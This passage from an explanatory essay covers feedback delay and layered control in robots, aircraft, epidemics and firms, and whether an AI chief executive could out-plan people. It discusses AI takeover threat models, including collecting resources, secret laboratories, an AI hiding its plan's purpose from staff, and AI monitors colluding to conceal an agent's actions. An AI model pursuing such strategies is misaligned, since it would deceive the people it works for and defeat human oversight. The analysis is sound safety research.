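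This arrangement also depends on having something safe to do while waiting for a new plan. A Mars rover can stop overnight and usually lose little more than a day's driving, because the rocks around it don't move. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger, so its fast layer must be able to get it to the side of the road.

### Two speeds in current robots

Many robots now use neural networks where Alfred had hand-written rules, but designers still separate slow planning from fast movement. For example, the simulated robot's plans in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* were typically almost 10 seconds old. At 50 commands a second, a common rate for movement networks, an arm would carry out about 500 commands in that time.

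These speeds are similar to those of 3T in the 1990s, whose controller ran in milliseconds and whose planner took seconds to tens of seconds. Computers are far faster now, but the models they run are also far larger.

A movement network can learn tasks that would be hard to specify as rules, such as making a bed. But learning to predict the next movements from demonstrations does not by itself teach it to recognize failures, such as the robot dropping what it was holding. Designers have to add failure detection separately, as ProLoop does with a second network that checks whether each subgoal is complete.

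## How feedback delay limits control

A day's delay does little harm to a rover on Mars because its surroundings barely change. So premise 5 of the reply, that feedback reaches an AI director soon enough, depends on both the length of the delay and how fast errors grow.

### Old information and growing errors

In the earlier example of a boat blown about by gusts, the agent always knew where the boat was. Suppose it now learns the boat's position d steps late, and that any error is multiplied by a at each step:

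x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

As before, u is the steering and w is a random gust with standard deviation 1. If a is less than 1, the boat drifts back to its course by itself. If a is 1, it stays where the gusts leave it. If a is greater than 1, the current carries it away faster the further off course it is.

The agent remembers its own steering, so it can calculate where the boat would be now if there had been no gusts since the last observation. The best it can do is to cancel that predicted error. It cannot cancel the gusts it doesn't yet know about. The latest of these adds 1 to the variance of the error, the one before has been growing for a step and adds a², and so on. The smallest possible variance is therefore

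1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d).

The table shows the standard deviation, which is the square root of this sum.

| Growth per step | No delay | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| a = 1.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 16 |

With a = 0.8, the error levels off at about 1.7 as the delay grows, the same as with no steering. Very late information is useless here, but the agent can manage without it. With a = 1.2, a delay of four steps causes about as much error as a delay of twelve with a = 1. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of research on outdated data, describes the same pattern for estimates of a system's state: the error approaches a fixed value in stable systems and grows exponentially with the age of the data in unstable ones.

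### When no action is strong enough

So far the agent could steer as hard as it liked. Suppose instead that it can change the boat's position by at most 2 per step, with a = 1.2. At a distance of 10, the current adds 2 per step, which the agent's strongest action just cancels. Beyond 10, the error grows whatever the agent does, unless a run of gusts happens to push the boat back.

For example, suppose one large gust pushes the boat 5 off course and no others follow. An agent that responds at once corrects the error in four steps. It can still recover after a delay of up to three steps, but with a three-step delay the error grows to 8.6 and the correction takes 11 steps. With a four-step delay, the error reaches 10.4 and the agent loses control of the boat.

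Gunter Stein, a Honeywell flight-control engineer, warned in a 1989 lecture that a controller of limited strength can stabilize an unstable system only within a certain range. The lecture was published as Stein (2003), *Respect the Unstable*. It illustrates the limit with a simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that a pilot could not fly it for long without automatic control. The simulated aircraft handled small commands, though it overshot. As the commands grew, its control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 because of unstable oscillations involving control surfaces that had reached their limits. Even after engineers redesigned the control software, a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons.

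### Stick balancing

In continuous time, if an unstable system's errors grow at rate p, an error left alone for a time T is multiplied by e^(pT). The same factor limits every linear controller with a delay of T. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that the controlled system must amplify measurement errors by at least e^(pT) at some frequency. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives the same minimum for the amplification of disturbances.

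The proof uses a function M(s) that describes how measurement errors of each frequency affect the system:

1. Any controller that stabilizes the system makes M(p) = 1.
2. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−sT) to M. At s = p this factor is e^(−pT), so the rest of M must equal e^(pT) there.
3. At ordinary frequencies the delay shifts a signal in time without changing its size, so M is as large as the rest of it.
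4. A function of this kind cannot be larger at p than its peak over ordinary frequencies, so M reaches at least e^(pT) at some frequency.

The result does not depend on the controller. A better controller can reduce the amplification at some frequencies only by increasing it at others.

Balancing a stick upright on the hand is a simple test. For a light stick, p is about √(g/l), where g is gravitational acceleration and l is two-thirds of the stick's length. Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones because they fall faster. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing the stick move and correcting it. The table gives the minimum amplification for two sticks.

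| Length of stick | 0.2 s delay | 0.3 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 cm | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 37.5 cm | 3.5 | 6.5 | 23 |

A stick a quarter as long has twice the growth rate, which squares the amplification.

Where the person looks also matters, because a poorly chosen measurement can do more harm than a faster-growing error. These figures assume that the person watches a point at least two-thirds of the way up the stick. If they can see only a point at half that height, Leong and Doyle's formula multiplies the minimum by a further 5.8, which makes the long stick harder to balance than the short one.

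As a working rule, Åström recommends keeping pT below 0.33, which corresponds to an amplification of about 1.4. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this would require a stick about 12 metres long. People balance much shorter ones, so the rule sets a comfortable margin rather than the limit of what is possible.

Control is harder still when the length of the delay is unknown. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, consider controllers that have to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. If errors grow exponentially, linear controllers with fixed settings cannot raise that maximum beyond a certain limit. Controllers that change over time can exceed that limit.

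### Epidemics and growing rivals

The factor e^(pT) equals 2 raised to the number of doublings during the delay. If a rival company doubles in size every six months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 during a three-month delay and 16 during a two-year delay.

These figures are only a rough guide to how far a situation can move before a firm responds. The theorem assumes a linear system with a constant growth rate, but a rival eventually runs out of new customers to win. A firm also may not need to keep its rival at any particular size. Many business problems do not grow exponentially. A badly designed form that wastes an hour a day will waste the same amount next year, so the time lost by finding out late is predictable.

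Epidemics fit the theory better, because each infection leads to more. If infections double every three days and the figures are two weeks old, the true number is about 25 times the reported one. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, used a model checked against several real outbreaks to study whether authorities could manage an outbreak using daily test reports. Strong measures to suppress the virus could work if they began early, but milder measures to limit its spread could fail because of the combined effect of delay, unstable growth and uncertainty.

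The boat example suggests why. Strong measures bring *a* below 1, so the outbreak shrinks even if the figures are late. Milder measures meant to hold infections steady keep *a* close to 1, and the authorities have to keep adjusting them using old information.

### Predicting the present

An agent that treats old information as current can create new errors. Suppose a = 1, the information is one step old, and the agent always steers to cancel the last error it saw. A gust pushes the boat 1 metre off course. The agent sees this one step later and steers back on course. But its next observation still shows the boat 1 metre off, so it steers again and overshoots. The boat's position runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow.

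If the agent instead cancels only a quarter of the observed error at each step, the boat returns more slowly but doesn't overshoot. This gentler response doesn't work if errors grow too fast. With a = 1.2, correcting a fixed fraction of the last observed error can stabilize the boat only if the information is at most four steps old. With older information, any correction strong enough to keep the error from growing steadily in one direction makes the boat swing back and forth more and more widely.

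The other solution is to predict the system's current state. An agent that remembers its first correction knows that the boat should already be back on course, so it doesn't steer again. The Smith predictor, which Otto Smith invented in 1957, is a controller that makes this kind of prediction. It runs two copies of a model of the system, one with the delay and one without. It steers the copy without the delay as if it were the real system, and corrects for any difference between the delayed copy's output and the actual measurements.

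The original design fails for unstable systems because small differences between the model and the system grow. The predictor must restart from the latest measurement each time, as the agent in the first example does. That agent's errors in the table are the smallest possible, so prediction cannot reduce them.

The method also depends on an accurate model. If the model assumes that errors grow by 10% per step when they really grow by 20%, the predicted error is 30% too low after four steps and 65% too low after twelve.

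Animals also rely on prediction. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* examines how animals use copies of their motor commands to predict the results, and gives table tennis as an example. A top player's forehand stroke takes less than 200 milliseconds, and the arm takes about 160 milliseconds to respond to what the eyes see. Most of the stroke is over before the player can correct it by sight. In the controller the study tested, an accurate model made performance independent of sensor readings, so slow and noisy sensors did not degrade it.

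### Earlier signals, reserves and slower growth

A leading indicator shortens the delay by measuring something that changes sooner. Early in the pandemic, *Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) proposed testing a random sample of people every day to measure how fast infections were growing. Deaths and confirmed cases lag behind infections and leave out people without symptoms. Its model suggests that faster feedback would let a country reopen safely while infections were still much higher, and so spend much less time in lockdown. But the tests cost money, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate, with random error that an unstable system amplifies too.

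Reserves, such as cash, stock or spare staff, let an organization respond more strongly. In the boat example with a gust of 5, the agent had to act within three steps. It would have seven steps if it could steer twice as hard, and eleven if it could steer four times as hard. Reserves therefore have to grow exponentially to make up for a linear increase in delay, and they sit idle most of the time.

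It may be better to make errors grow more slowly, as a cyclist does by slowing down on a rough path. Stein suggests that designers build aircraft less unstable than the X-29, but a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and works against the lift from the wings. The X-29's designers made it unstable to avoid these losses.

Some systems are unstable only under certain conditions, which operators can try to avoid. The Chernobyl reactor was stable at its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat but unstable at low power, so the rules allowed sustained operation only above 700 megawatts. On the night of the 1986 accident, the operators ran it at 200 and switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. Stein criticizes the designers for relying on written rules when they could have built reliable hardware to enforce them.

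### Quick reflexes and slow planning

Layered robots reduce delay by using faster local loops, but it is hard to make a loop both fast and accurate. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) use nerves to explain this in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which send signals quickly but carry little information, or many thin ones, which are slower but carry more.

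They apply this to a mountain biker on a bumpy, winding trail. The rider sees bends in advance but feels bumps only after hitting them. What matters is the total delay T, which is the time taken to sense, decide and respond, minus any advance warning. If each disturbance is at most 1 and R is the number of bits that the nerve carries per step, the worst error is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1).

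The first term comes from delay and the second from inaccuracy. With enough warning, the first term disappears and a slow, accurate nerve is best, but a fast, less accurate one is better when there is no warning.

Suppose R is a tenth of the signalling delay, there are no other delays, and bumps and bends are equally large. A reflex layer for the bumps does best with a delay of about four steps, and its worst error is 7.1. A planning layer that sees bends 20 steps ahead can use all 20 steps to send an accurate signal, which leaves an error of only 0.3. The total error is about 7.5, compared with 9.8 at best if both layers had to use the same kind of nerve.

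The human eye has a similar division of labour. The nerve that carries signals about head movements has about 20,000 thick fibres and lets the eyes respond within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, and the eyes take about 100 milliseconds to respond to its signals. Readers can check the effect by shaking a hand in front of their eyes, then keeping the hand still and shaking their head. The hand blurs at one or two shakes per second when the hand moves, but only above about 20 when the head moves.

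Nakahira and colleagues tested the theory on people who steered along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. People's errors with both bends and jolts resembled the sum of their errors with each alone. This suggests that the two layers work fairly independently, although the correlation was moderate, at 0.57. In a second experiment, the error from added delay and coarser steering together was also roughly the sum of the errors from each, but only four people took part.

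*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) extends the formula to systems in which errors grow by a factor of *a* at each step. In these systems, the error from inaccurate information also grows during the delay, so inaccuracy does more harm when the information is late. If 2^R is not greater than *a*, the information is too coarse for any controller to stabilize the system, however quickly it arrives.

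The same work points out that the arrangement would fail if the trail forced the rider to change route faster than vision could handle. An AI director would face the same limit. It could prepare for the end of a patent years ahead, so slow reports would do little harm. A rival's surprise launch is more like a bump in the trail, and somebody closer to the customers would have to respond first.

### What faster thinking can shorten

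Feedback delay includes the time to observe a change, send the information, choose a response, carry it out and wait for it to take effect. Faster thinking directly shortens only the time spent choosing a response.

In large animals, delays that a quicker brain would not shorten can matter a lot. According to *Scale Effects between Body Size and Limb Design in Quadrupedal Mammals* (2013), nerve signals travel at nearly the same speed in a 5-gram shrew as in an elephant weighing more than 3 tonnes. They have much further to go in the elephant, so it responds much later. Once the signal arrives, the animal still has to move its limbs. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, call the time this takes inertial delay.

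It can be hard to tell which part of a system limits control. Stein attributed the X-29's limits mainly to its flight computers and to the bending of its body. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025) reexamined NASA's records. It confirmed Stein's general conclusions, but found that the computers were fast enough and that the body began to vibrate only at higher frequencies than Stein had assumed.

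Suppose a firm takes a month to decide on a new price, two months to introduce it, six months for customers to react and three months to collect the results. An AI that decided instantly would cut the delay from 12 months to 11. A rival that doubles every six months would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 during the delay, instead of 4.

An AI could do more by using its speed to build a better model of the market, or to find early signs of customers' reactions in data the firm already collects. The customers would still take six months to react, so for most of that time the AI would be acting on a prediction of their reaction.

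## Does an unpredictable world make long-range strategy pointless?

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that even with instant feedback, an AI director might gain little from planning years ahead if nobody can foresee what a market or a government will do that far ahead. This is the brittleness critique applied to strategy. Replanning more often does not obviously answer it, because each new plan would rest on another poor forecast.

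### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman address the fear that an AI could take control from humanity by out-planning it. They accept that AI may far outperform people in many fields, and that someone may build a system able to pursue a strategy over years. But they doubt that such a system would have much of an advantage.

The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a mix of stocks to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been tried. People will have powerful AI to help with short-term goals, so a hostile AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who have that help.

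Barak and Edelman then argue that extra intelligence improves predictions less and less as the horizon lengthens. They use weather as an example. A detailed simulation is far better than the historical average at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but no better at forecasting a particular day several months away. At that range even the best forecaster can only use a simple rule of thumb, which takes little skill. They expect companies and countries, which contain many hard-to-predict people, to be "chaotic" in the loose sense that small differences at the start grow until they swamp the forecast. If strategy depends on forecasts, a human chief executive with AI advisers should do about as well as an AI chief executive.

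They compare the AI executive's strategies to a chess program's decision to sacrifice its queen. The only justification for the sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and replies, and if a business strategy were justified that way, a company's board would have to trust the AI blindly. But an AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss would raise market share, and the board can check whether it does.

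Barak and Edelman also thought long-term strategy would be hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system rewarded only after 100 steps will reach the reward in about 0.6% of its attempts. A company also can't go back to an earlier point and try a different choice, as a chess program can.

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages, and Barak concludes that the model "can conceive and execute long-term plans". By the 2022 definition, though, this was a short-term goal, because mathematicians can check the result as soon as it is finished. The problem also stayed the same while the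 model worked on it. The example shows that a model can sustain a long line of reasoning, but not whether that would help much in a market.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use Swedish army entrance test results, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for men in various occupations.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
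|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Parliamentarians | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Some argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. But leaders score lower than doctors, whose decisions mostly have shorter horizons.

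This is weak evidence. Doctors and lawyers must pass demanding exams to enter their professions, and chief executives don't. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, although running a large firm presumably involves longer horizons and more people. The table records who holds each job, not how much better a cleverer person would do it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that boards may trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. That would produce the same pattern even if intelligence were very useful to a chief executive.

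Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. But Edelman, posting as benedelman in an online discussion of the essay, agreed that this point "might be the weakest in the article". Edelman added that good evidence about intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find, and called this a major source of doubt about the whole thesis. Edelman also suggested that even if cleverer executives do perform better, advisers with short-term AI might help as much. Simulated companies run by language models now offer a more direct test than army exams.

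### Twelve bounces of a pinball

For some physical systems, we can calculate how far ahead anyone could predict. Heninger (2023) does this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has radius R, and the gaps between them are L wide.

1. A ball that is off-centre by a distance b hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
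2. A small error db in the ball's position changes this angle by db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R.
3. The bounce doubles the error in the angle, so the ball's direction is wrong by at least 2db/R.
4. The ball travels at least L to the next disk, so its position there is wrong by at least (2L/R)db.

With R at 2 cm and L at 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, reaches at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Since nobody can place a ball more precisely than to within the size of an atom, no intelligence can predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

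The calculation also shows why measuring more accurately helps so little. A camera accurate to 0.1 mm allows predictions for about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds only eight or nine.

Even if prediction has a limit, people may not have reached it. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machinery might predict eight bounces better than people can. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a short reply to such arguments, objects that they prove too much, because if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule it out for humans too. According to the reply, the open question is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover, and there is no reason to assume that little is left.

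That is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence harmless. Barak and Edelman make the weaker claim that an AI's remaining advantage over people with AI tools would be small. AI Impacts doubts even this. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, so skill may still matter in a chaotic world. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, so this advantage is smaller than one might expect, but not necessarily close to zero.

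### Steering without forecasts

A more basic objection is that people can often control what they cannot predict. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given day next year, but a roof will keep a house dry either way. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They mostly keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

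In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a system even while it is in a chaotic region, which is possible because small causes have large effects there. A chaotic system typically has many repeating paths that it would follow forever if undisturbed, but the slightest error drives it away from them. Their method is to wait until the system comes near one of these paths, then keep it there with a tiny adjustment on each cycle.

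Heninger's board has a path of this kind. A ball moving exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce back and forth forever. Suppose magnets under the board can return the ball to within 0.1 mm of this line after each bounce. If errors grow fivefold, the ball is 0.5 mm off at the next disk, and the magnets correct it again. This can keep the ball near the line indefinitely, far beyond the 12 bounces that anyone could predict.

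If the magnets act only on every second bounce, the error reaches 2.5 mm, which they can still correct. If they act only on every fourth, it reaches 6.25 cm and the ball has already missed the disk. Making the magnets ten times as precise would allow only one more bounce between corrections. Frequent corrections therefore help far more than precision, because errors multiply during delays in an unstable system. Control also ends soon after the corrections stop. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily.

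A strategist can sometimes avoid constant correction by changing the system. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, whose swings are normally chaotic. Rapid vibration can hold it upright. The vibration stays the same wherever the rods are, so this is open-loop control, and it works because it makes small errors shrink. A company does something similar when it signs a ten-year electricity contract, since it no longer has to forecast the price.

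So poor forecasts don't imply that strategy is useless. But human executives also take steps that don't depend on accurate forecasts, such as building roofs and signing contracts. An AI would have an advantage only if it were better at finding what can be controlled, or at continuing to monitor and influence it.

### Advantages that accumulate

The comparison with weather may also be misleading. Weather varies within limits, so for a day far enough ahead, a forecast based on today's conditions is no more accurate than the historical average. Critics of the 2022 essay replied that money and technology are different because they accumulate. A firm that gets ahead can invest its gains, and neither its wealth nor its knowledge has to return to an average.

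Suppose one firm grows 1% a month faster than its rival on average, but luck shifts the gap between them by about 5% in a typical month. The better firm has only a 58% chance of being ahead after one month, but an 84% chance after 25 months and a 98% chance after 100. The distant outcome is easier to predict than next month's in this example because the firm's advantage grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time.

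The example assumes that the advantage lasts, that the rival does not copy it, and that no run of bad luck bankrupts the better firm first. It is also open to Barak's reply that the predictable part of the future usually follows a simple rule, and that complicated strategies mostly respond to noise. "Grow faster and reinvest" is such a rule, and a human executive can follow it too. The extra 1% might come from better engineering or cheaper production, which are short-term tasks that both firms in the thought experiment would give to AI.

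The critics also pointed out that change happens at many speeds, so a planner can start with the slow processes and fit the faster ones to them. An electricity company might use population trends over 20 years to decide how many power stations to build, then schedule construction over several years and set each day's output from the latest weather forecast. It can make the first decision without an accurate weather forecast for 2040. Layered robots work similarly, with a planner that chooses the route and faster layers that handle obstacles. This approach fails if a fast event changes the slow trend, as when a war or an invention makes the power stations unnecessary.

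### Chains and options

Some plans work only if a long series of forecasts proves correct. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. Chaos makes such a plan absurd because some step in the chain will depend on something nobody can predict.

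Even ordinary plans become fragile when they are long. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds about 11% of the time. If the planner notices each failure and can try up to three different approaches at every step, each with the same 80% chance, the plan's chance of success rises to 92%. If one failure in ten is irreversible, that chance falls to 74%. The planner needs prompt feedback and alternatives for this, but not better forecasts.

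The most robust steps are useful in many different futures. An agent can collect money, computing power and skilled staff before it knows exactly how it will use them, because they help whatever happens next. Barak and Edelman list things that a takeover might require, including very profitable companies, successful political campaigns in several countries, and secret laboratories. A company's profits remain useful if a campaign fails. Secret laboratories are much riskier, because being discovered once could end the whole attempt.

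In a recent online comment, Barak expresses a similar preference, advising AI safety researchers to do work with a measurable benefit within a few years because the future beyond that is "extremely uncertain". Barak also warns against making things worse now in order to make them better later, since people who try this usually only make things worse. As a general rule this would be too strict, because every investment means giving something up now for a benefit later. The warning is sounder when the benefit depends on many other people reacting as predicted.

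### Opponents who also replan

Competitors, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. AI Impacts suggests that patterns in markets tend to disappear because people look for them and act on them. A strategy that works may therefore stop working once rivals notice it.

A simple rival can cancel a clever plan by reacting quickly. Suppose an AI director reviews its prices every 13 weeks and cuts them to win customers. If a rival matches every cut within a week, the AI has the lower price for at most one week in 13. If the rival also takes 13 weeks to respond, the AI has the lower price for the whole period. This defence works only against moves that a rival can see and copy in time, so it does little against a patent or a factory that takes three years to build.

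Predictable opponents can also make planning easier. If the AI knows that its rival will match any price cut, it can use a cut to drain the rival's cash. Barak's 2026 essay accepts that a much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy, except for any random choices, and could use moves that the opponent doesn't know exist. In a game where one player guesses which hand holds a coin, a person who picks the left hand 70% of the time will lose 70% of rounds to a good predictor. If they choose the hand at random with equal odds, they lose only half the rounds, however clever the guesser is, but randomizing doesn't protect a player against a move they don't know about.

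This is a notable concession from a co-author of the 2022 essay. Barak's more recent arguments depend more on the balance of power than on the limits of foresight. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. Similarly, aligned AI systems could contain a hostile one if they had more computing power. Edelman likewise expected deterrence and coordination to work against an AI as long as it was not much more capable than its human-run adversaries.

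Containment also requires the defenders to react in time. Barak worries that the US Congress and courts have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch, and may be unable to restrain a government that acts at AI speed. Here the defenders have the slower feedback loop, so an agent could finish several moves before they responded to the first.

The defenders' own AI systems must also be on their side. Barak thinks today's models can monitor one another because each does the task it is given, even if it does so badly. If the models shared an agenda of their own, 100 monitors watching one agent could all agree to hide what it was doing. Barak would consider it a warning sign if models behaved in ways that make sense only if they have the same long-term goals whether acting or monitoring.

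## Can an organization serve as an AI's fast layers?

If premise 4 of the reply is right, a company's staff and software can serve as fast layers beneath Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive, so the AI would not have to react to every late delivery or broken till.

### A company in three layers

The three layers of the standard robot design have rough counterparts in, for example, a supermarket chain.

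| Layer | In a supermarket chain | Usual response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Cashiers, shelf stackers, software that blocks suspicious card payments | Seconds to hours |
| Sequencer | Store managers and dispatchers, who run routines for deliveries, rotas and breakdowns | Hours to weeks |
| Deliberator | Head office, which plans new stores, price policy and takeovers | Months to years |

A robot's fast layer needs something safe to do while it waits for a new plan. Companies usually meet this requirement easily. For example, a supermarket still opens every morning even if its head office sends no instructions for a month.

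But a robot's controller stores almost nothing, whereas shop staff remember, make plans and often know things that head office does not. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that such knowledge is too scattered for a central planner to collect, so the people on the spot should decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens his argument because it turns more local knowledge into data and lets head office process more data at once.

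In their model, a headquarters can process information from only K of its N local units. Coordination from the centre multiplies the return on a local manager's efforts by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could earn without the headquarters. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.5, coordination has to multiply returns by about 7.6 to guarantee that centralizing pays if headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

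Some retailers centralized in this way decades ago. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used live forecasts of customer numbers to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

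Both companies moved work from the middle layer to the centre and left the quickest work in the shops. This suited them because sales and stock are easy to count. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people on the spot to keep an advantage longer where decisions depend on rare cases or on signals such as a customer's tone of voice.

### Failures that nobody reports

Gat wanted a robot's feedback loops to detect their own failures, and some factories have a similar rule. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. The rule works because many faults are immediately visible, and because Toyota treats pulling the cord as part of the job.

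Software failures can take longer to notice. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, describes a tool that the health-records company Epic supplied to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that teams of language-model agents can also overlook evidence of their own mistakes.

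People may also see a failure and hide it. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission, and the authorities fined the bank $185 million in 2016. The totals that reached senior managers counted the accounts accurately but no longer measured what customers wanted. An AI with access to every record could have checked how many of the accounts anyone used, but only if something had prompted it to check.

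Milder distortions also compound. If each of four levels of management understates a problem by a fifth, the director learns of only 41% of it.

### Orders that staff interpret

Orders can change meaning as they pass down through an organization. Wells Fargo's leaders wanted customers to use more of the bank's services, but in the branches the order that mattered was to meet a quota.

An employee, unlike a motor, decides what a command means. This is often an advantage, as it was for the walkers who found a subway station from one sentence of directions. Employers depend on it so much that trade unions can slow work down through a "work-to-rule", in which staff follow every written instruction exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so an AI that learned a company's procedures from its documents would miss some of what makes them work.

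Employees can also refuse orders or report them to the police. An AI whose plan would alarm its staff would have to hide the purpose of their work. But people who don't know the purpose of a task cannot tell which unexpected events matter to it, so they make a poorer fast layer. The AI would have to choose between secrecy and the local initiative that premise 4 relies on.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile's government once tried to build an automatic system for passing problems up through a large part of its industry. It nationalized many companies after Salvador Allende became president in 1970, and the following year it brought in the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. Project Cybersyn was to have four parts:

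- a network of telex machines, which exchanged typed messages by wire, linking factories with the capital, Santiago
- software to check daily figures, such as output, raw materials and absenteeism, for unusual changes
- a simulator of the national economy for testing policies
- an operations room where officials could see the results and make decisions.

The designers wanted to leave each problem with the people closest to it for as long as possible. A warning would go first to the factory, which had a set time to deal with it. If the problem persisted, an alert would go up to the next level of management, and eventually to the national development agency.

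The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, before much of this was in regular use. The telex network did work, and when lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were short and which lorries and roads were available. The checking software ran on a mainframe, but the historian Eden Medina reports that only about a quarter of the nationalized companies were connected to the system in any form by May 1973. The simulator remained experimental, and officials never used the prototype operations room for routine decisions.

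During the strike, then, the useful part was that people could message one another quickly. Nobody found out whether automatic escalation would have worked over several years. The factories also supplied their own figures, and a manager who knows that a bad number will alert his superiors has a reason to misreport it.

### How long it takes to combine reports

Even honest reports take time to combine. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges a firm's structure by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out a decision.

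Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, study a firm that sets its output by forecasting total demand across many sales offices. Suppose a manager takes a week to digest up to ten figures and produce one result, which another manager can then use. Working backwards from the final forecast, it can depend on

- at most 1 figure less than a week old
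- at most 10 figures less than two weeks old
- at most 100 figures less than three weeks old
- at most 1,000 figures less than four weeks old.

If the firm has 1,000 offices and uses one figure from each, at least 900 of the figures must be three weeks old or more. Hiring more managers doesn't help, because the results still have to pass through a chain of people to become a single forecast. Van Zandt and Radner call this an "iron law of delay".

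The delay comes from making one decision for everybody. Suppose 1,000 separate firms each choose the better of two projects, and an administrator can compare two projects in a day. With enough administrators, all the firms can choose in one day. If the firms merge and want the best 1,000 of their 2,000 projects, comparing them in pairs takes at least ten days.

A large firm does not have to perform worse for this reason. It can use what it learns in one market to forecast others, and unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. It can also combine fresh figures from a few offices with older figures from the rest. Van Zandt and Radner prove that larger firms always have lower average costs under one set of assumptions, but under others, delay limits how large an efficient firm can be. Their model leaves out incentives, so its managers never distort their reports.

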